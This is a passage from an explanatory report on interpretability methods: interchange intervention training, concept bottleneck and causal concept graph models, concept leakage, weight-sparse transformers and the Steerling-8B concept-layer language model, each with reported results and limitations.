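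The four directions do not fully describe the motion, because the edit's effect quickly spread through the rest of the state. Edits to position failed the tests for specificity. The network had also trained on examples with altered velocities, which may have made velocity edits easier. The experiment does show that a brief, compact edit can have a lasting and predictable effect in a small system whose correct future is known exactly. The closest parallel in language models is Bao and colleagues' prompt-only vectors, which remained effective with about 1,000 tokens of added context in a 32-billion-parameter model.

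### When is a located variable worth having?

A developer who wants a visible change in style or subject, and can test for it, has little reason to look for a variable first. Prompting takes less work and is usually more selective, and retraining can change many behaviours that a prompt cannot. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with autoencoder features as "controlled damage" and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

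Intervening on a variable can change one behaviour without affecting others, so it is worth looking for the variable when the desired change is narrow and examples of it are scarce or ambiguous. In the parity network, fixing A leaves the comparison of X3 and X4 intact, whereas retraining on a few examples might not. In large models this advantage is still mostly unproven, since the measured side effects of steering are often as large as those of fine-tuning.

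A run-time edit is easier to reverse than full fine-tuning, because turning it off restores the original model exactly, while undoing fine-tuning requires a saved copy of the old weights. LoRA shares much of this advantage, since developers can store its matrices separately and remove them. Developers can also change the strength of an activation edit from one answer or token to the next.

The clearest advantage of a correctly located variable is that engineers can predict the effects of a change before making it. Using the adjacent-pairs model, an engineer can write down all 16 answers that the network should give with A fixed at 0, then check them. A wrong answer would expose a mistake before anyone relied on the edit. Retraining sets targets for the training examples but provides no comparable account of what should happen on other inputs, and neither do steering vectors tuned only for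 their effect on the output.

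## Can a network be trained or built to have a known causal structure?

Researchers have both trained and built networks to have a known causal structure, mostly using small networks and tasks whose structure they already understood. A developer who starts with a causal model can train a network to store each of the model's variables in chosen units, so nobody has to search for them afterwards. Other designs make the network base every decision on named concepts. A less restrictive approach removes most of a network's connections, which doesn't prescribe the algorithm it learns but makes that algorithm easier to find.

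### Training with swaps

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* describes interchange intervention training (IIT), which turns the test for causal abstraction into a training method.

1. Choose a high-level model that solves the task, and one of its intermediate variables.
2. Assign the variable to particular units of the network.
3. Run the same interchange intervention on the variable in the high-level model and in the network.
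4. Measure how far the network's output is from the high-level model's answer.
5. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the difference, and repeat with new pairs of inputs.

IIT fixes where a variable should be represented and trains the network's weights accordingly, whereas DAS looks for the variable in a frozen network. At each training step, the weights before the swapped units receive gradients through both the base run and the source run, because both runs contributed to the output.

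Developers can add the penalty for failed swaps to the ordinary task loss:

L = Σ CE(N(x), y) + λ · Σ CE(N(b, s), H(b, s))

CE is the cross-entropy loss, which DAS also minimises. The first sum runs over examples x with correct answers y. The second runs over pairs of a base b and a source s, and its target is the high-level model's answer after the swap. The constant λ sets the weight given to the swaps.

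A tiny network shows what the second sum adds. It decides whether two inputs are both 1, using two units:

H1 = 0.45·X1 + 0.05·X2

H2 = 0.05·X1 + 0.50·X2

The network answers yes if H1 + H2 is greater than 1, which is right for all four inputs. The high-level model keeps X1 in one variable and X2 in the other. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0). Taking H1 from the source gives 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95, so the network answers no. The same swap in the high-level model combines X1 = 1 from the source with X2 = 1 from the base, so it answers yes. Six of the 32 swaps fail in this way, so the IIA is 81.25% although the ordinary accuracy is perfect. One training step on this swap raises the two large weights by about 0.05 each and slightly adjusts the output. All 32 swaps then succeed, and the answers to the four inputs stay the same.

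### What the swaps added

The paper tests IIT on three tasks. In the first, an image network receives a grid of four handwritten digits. The answer is the top-right digit if the top-left digit is 0 to 3, the bottom-left if it is 4 to 6, and the bottom-right if it is 7 to 9. The training grids never had certain digits in certain places, such as a 1, 2 or 3 in the top right, so the test shows whether the network has learned the general rule.

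| Training | Accuracy on test grids (%) | IIA on test grids (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 20.6 |
| Ordinary, with each digit readable from its units | 0.0 | 20.5 |
| Data augmentation | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| IIT | 93.9 | 94.9 |
| IIT, with each digit readable from its units | 96.0 | 96.6 |
| IIT without swaps between positions | 0.1 | 16.9 |

For the second row, the researchers also trained the network so that a linear classifier could read each digit from the units assigned to it. This training alone did not improve the network's answers, which fits the earlier finding that a network may not use information that a probe can read.

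IIT succeeded only when the swaps could move a digit's representation from one position to another, which taught the network to treat a 3 in one corner the same as a 3 in another. Swaps within a single position did not help. Data augmentation, which cut and pasted images between positions, came within about three points of IIT. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from teaching the network this equivalence, whether through its inputs or its activations.

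In the second task, a network reads a command and a map and moves an agent to the right object. On commands with new combinations of size and shape, accuracy rose from 42% with ordinary training to 66% with IIT, and to 75% when the researchers also made the variables readable. When the agent had to move in new directions, the best method got only 15% of cases right, with an IIA of 12%. A structure trained on one set of inputs may therefore largely fail on another.

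The third task is the sentence comparison on which BERT had earlier partly learned the phrase-by-phrase structure. With IIT, the model's accuracy and IIA were both close to 100% if the researchers placed the variable in layer 6 or later. Data augmentation also gave near-perfect accuracy, but IIA was very low, which means that the model did not have the intended variable in the intended place.

### What zero loss leaves open

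If the swap loss for a variable is zero for every pair of inputs, the high-level model correctly predicts the network's answer after every swap of that variable. This guarantee covers only one variable at a time and only final answers, so it has the same gaps as a perfect IIA. It also doesn't cover other kinds of intervention.

For example, a parity network could keep A in a unit P and a spare copy of A in another unit. Its later layers could use P when P is exactly 0 or 1, and the copy otherwise. Swaps only put a 0 or a 1 into P, so the network passes the test on all 256 pairs. But if an engineer sets P to 0.5, hoping to make the network ignore the first two bits, the later layers use the copy and those bits still affect the answer. Training on such interventions too would remove this second route through the copy, but the engineer would have to think of them first.

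Tomaszewski (2026) points out in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* that IIT also needs someone to supply the structure. This limits IIT to tasks for which people can already write at least part of a solution.

### Training an explainer

One way round that limit is to use another network as the model to match. Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *CAuSE*, apply IIT to a language model that explains the decisions of a finished classifier of images and text, such as one that detects hateful memes. The classifier has an encoder, which turns the input into a vector, and a small head, which turns the vector into a decision. The language model writes an explanation from the same vector, and a copy of the head then has to reach the classifier's decision from the language model's output. The training loss has four parts:

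L = L_text + L_match + L_swap + L_weights

L_text rewards explanations that resemble human-written ones. L_match penalises the copied head for disagreeing with the original, and L_swap penalises disagreement after the same swap is made in both heads, using a random 20% of units at each step. L_weights keeps the two heads' weights similar, and the classifier never changes.

To test the explainer, the researchers altered the encoder's vector so that the classifier changed its decision, then checked whether the explainer's output changed to match. Their score combined this result with how often the explainer still produced a usable output. The full method scored best in 10 of 12 combinations of classifier and dataset. For example, with one classifier on the memes, it scored 51.5, compared with 40.7 without the swap and weight terms.

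The explanations became less like human ones. One classifier answered yes when asked whether a picture showed a storm, and the explanation was that the picture was black and white. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues suggest that this may reveal a real shortcut, but the training does not establish that it does. The copied head receives the language model's scores for every word in its vocabulary, whereas the user sees only the words it chose. Information can therefore reach the head without appearing in the sentence, and the swaps do not test whether the sentence gives the classifier's actual reason. Two annotators rated how well the explanations justified the decisions on a scale from 1 to 5. The method averaged 2.5, compared with 2.3 for a language model trained only on human explanations.

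### Decisions that pass through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model builds the variables into the architecture. One network predicts a set of concepts from the input, and a second, usually much simpler, predicts the answer from those concepts alone:

P(Y, V | X) = P(Y | V) · P(V | X)

X is the input, V the concepts, and Y the answer. For parity, the concepts could be A and B, which would be the second network's only inputs. Training requires labels for both the concepts and the answer.

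Users intervene by correcting a concept. If a model looking at an X-ray misses a sign that a doctor can see, the doctor sets that concept to 1 and the second network recalculates the diagnosis. Concept embedding models, a popular variant, represent each concept by two vectors, one for when it is present (c⁺) and one for when it is absent (c⁻). They mix the two according to the predicted probability p:

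c = p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻

Here, the doctor's correction sets p to 1, so the model uses c⁺ alone.

In both designs, a correction changes only the concept the user corrects. Chen and Zhao (2026) object in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* that this wastes expert effort, since learning that a patient smokes should also raise the estimated risk of lung cancer. Several newer models therefore arrange the concepts in a causal graph, so that a correction also changes the concepts downstream.

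In *Causal Concept Graph Models*, Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) let the network learn the graph during training. The loss penalizes loops, and a threshold removes weak connections. On photographs of faces, correcting seven groups of concepts raised accuracy on the remaining labels by about 15 percentage points. Ordinary bottlenecks achieved a similar gain only after users corrected every concept. Without corrections, the model's average accuracy was 78.2% on faces, compared with 79.6% for an opaque network, and 93.3% on pictures of animals and vehicles, compared with 94.9%.

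De Felice and colleagues instead build their causally reliable models around a graph meant to match causal relationships in the world. An algorithm proposes connections from the data. Where the data don't settle a connection's direction, a language model with access to relevant documents sets the direction or removes the connection. The table compares task accuracy. For the last two rows, the researchers deliberately left out some relevant concepts.

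| Task | Opaque network (%) | Plain bottleneck (%) | Concept embeddings (%) | Causally reliable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even, coloured digits | 91.2 | 93.9 | 93.7 | 94.2 |
| Slightly open mouth, faces | 75.0 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 74.7 |
| Survival, birds | 60.3 | 56.8 | 56.2 | 58.1 |
| Collapsed lung, X-rays | 80.0 | 76.6 | 80.1 | 80.5 |
| Breathlessness, concepts missing | 71.0 | 56.0 | 69.7 | 70.8 |
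| Blood pressure, concepts missing | 62.8 | 52.7 | 61.8 | 60.5 |

Using the causal graph lowers accuracy little or not at all on these tasks. However, the tasks are small classification problems, and people could list the useful concepts for most of them in advance.

### Leakage

The last two rows of the table also show a problem. When concepts are missing, the plain bottleneck loses accuracy, as it should without the information it needs. The other two lose hardly any, so they must be getting the missing information by some route other than the values of the named concepts.

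Leakage occurs when a concept's representation carries information beyond its label. Suppose a parity network has a unit for A that takes the value 0 when the first two bits match, 0.9 when only X1 is 1, and 1 when only X2 is 1. Rounding the unit to the nearest whole number always gives the correct value of A. But the difference between 0.9 and 1 also shows which bit was 1, and the next layer can use it, so the network's answer may depend on information that isn't in the label. If a user then "corrects" 0.9 to 1, the answer could change even though A was already right.

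An embedding can carry far more information beyond its label than a single number can. In *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) trained concept embedding models with broad labels such as "contains vegetables", then used sparse autoencoders to find narrower concepts in the embeddings, such as onions and carrots, that nobody had labelled. They turned these into new concepts that users can see and correct. But in the original model, setting "contains vegetables" to true gives the next layer a vector of information about the picture, not just the fact that it contains vegetables.

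Dominici and colleagues try to reduce leakage by training the later part of their model on the true concept labels instead of the predicted ones. Their design still gives every concept some information directly from the input, as does that of De Felice and colleagues, in which each concept is a weighted sum of its parents:

V_i = θ_1·V_1 + θ_2·V_2 + …

A separate network sets the weights θ for each input, so the weights carry extra information about that input. De Felice and colleagues credit this information for their model's high accuracy when concepts are missing. It also lets the input affect the answer by a second route, which the causal graph does not show.

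This limits what their fairness test shows. They invented a biased hiring rule in which attractive applicants counted as qualified, then held the "qualified" concept constant to block that influence. In their model, the effect of the "attractive" concept on hiring fell to exactly zero, while the other models still showed an effect. The architecture guarantees this result, because "attractive" has no other path to the decision in the causal graph. An attractive face could still affect the decision by changing the weights, and the test would not detect this because it changed the concept rather than the picture.

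### Transparent and wrong

A user can follow a causal graph even if it is wrong about the world. When Dominici and colleagues set "wearing lipstick" to true for one face, their model also switched its predictions to "attractive" and "heavy makeup". Lipstick and heavy makeup go together in the photographs, but putting on lipstick does not cause someone to wear heavy makeup. Dominici and colleagues state that their graph describes the model's reasoning, not the process that produced the data.

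De Felice and colleagues do aim for the true graph, and they counted their method's errors on simulated data. It made one error in a medical graph with eight true connections, seven in a graph of cell signals with 17, and 22 in a weather graph with 66. A plain bottleneck, which treats every concept as a direct cause of the answer, did much worse, with 117 errors on the weather graph. The models were about equally accurate with the learned graph and the true one. De Felice and colleagues take this as support for the learned graph, but it also means that a user could not detect the graph's errors by checking the model's accuracy.

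A correct graph does not guarantee correct concepts. In one experiment, all the odd digits were green in training and all the even ones were green in the test. The language model removed the false connection between colour and parity from the graph, but the causally reliable model still failed the test, as did all the others, because the network that recognised the digits had learned to rely on colour. The graph did make the error easier for a person to correct. When the researchers supplied the right digit, the model's accuracy rose to about 90%, more than any other model achieved.

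### Fewer connections

All of these methods need someone to name the variables first. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) avoid this requirement in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. At OpenAI, they trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. The sparsest models kept only about one weight in 1,000. A unit with so few connections cannot easily spread a concept over many others, so the researchers hope the model will learn simple mechanisms that people can read directly.

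They tested this on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when they fixed every other unit at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Deleting just the circuit severely harmed performance on the task, so the model relied on it.

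The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the string. Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted from this mechanism that a long list would dilute the average and cause the model to close too few brackets. The model made this error, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

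Gao and colleagues chose three tasks to study by hand because their circuits looked simple, and each took about a day to analyze. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also did other things. They also accept that replacing units with their averages is an imperfect test, and that full confidence would require something like causal scrubbing.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights instead of chosen tasks. They set a weight to zero, recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule counted as an explanation if restoring the weight there recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, restoring it everywhere else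 recovered at most 25%, and the rule kept working on new text.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule (%) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 15.0 |
| Sparse model, simple stories | 9.6 |
| Ordinary model, simple stories | 1.5 |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 0.4 |

The two story models share an architecture, so sparsity clearly helps. But at least 85% of the remaining weights in the sparse models have no such rule, and a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

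### The price, and the largest models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability, both to train and to run. Some of this is due to immature software and training methods, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones or to reach the level of the strongest models. They had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. But widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its predictions and its interpretability.

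They suggest two ways to use sparse models despite the computing power they require. One is to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and look for the same mechanisms in larger ordinary models. The other is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one on a narrow but important subject such as deception, with learned translations between their activations. In a first trial with a four-layer model, they changed the sparse model's representation of the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write the other type.

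Concept layers have been used at a much larger scale. Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs, passes its internal state through a layer of concepts before producing each piece of text. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that the model was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens and performs "within range" of models trained on two to seven times as much data. Users can strengthen or suppress a concept while the model is running. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that capability and interpretability improved together as training compute grew about a thousandfold. The company compares Steerling-8B with models of similar size, so we can't tell from these results whether a concept layer would hold back a frontier model.

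Guide Labs' model has a much weaker kind of structure than IIT or a causal graph provides. Only addition and multiplication connect its concepts to the output, so a user can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed. But three quarters of the concepts have no readable label. Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?*, a developer's review, counts 33,732 with labels and 101,196 without. Guide Labs also lists a small correction term that restores information the concepts miss. The concept layer does not explain the earlier transformer layers, which determine which concepts to activate.

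A commenter in a forum discussion of *Steerling-8B* worries that training units to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the labelled concepts do not drive its decisions. The exact arithmetic partly answers this, because an active concept changes the output by a known amount. But it does not show that a unit labelled "law" carries everything the model uses about law, or that it carries only information about law. Unlabelled concepts could carry the same information, so the model might still use it after the labelled concept is suppressed. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* gives a few examples in which an intervention removed an unwanted concept from the text. These are encouraging, but far from a systematic test of tens of thousands of labels.
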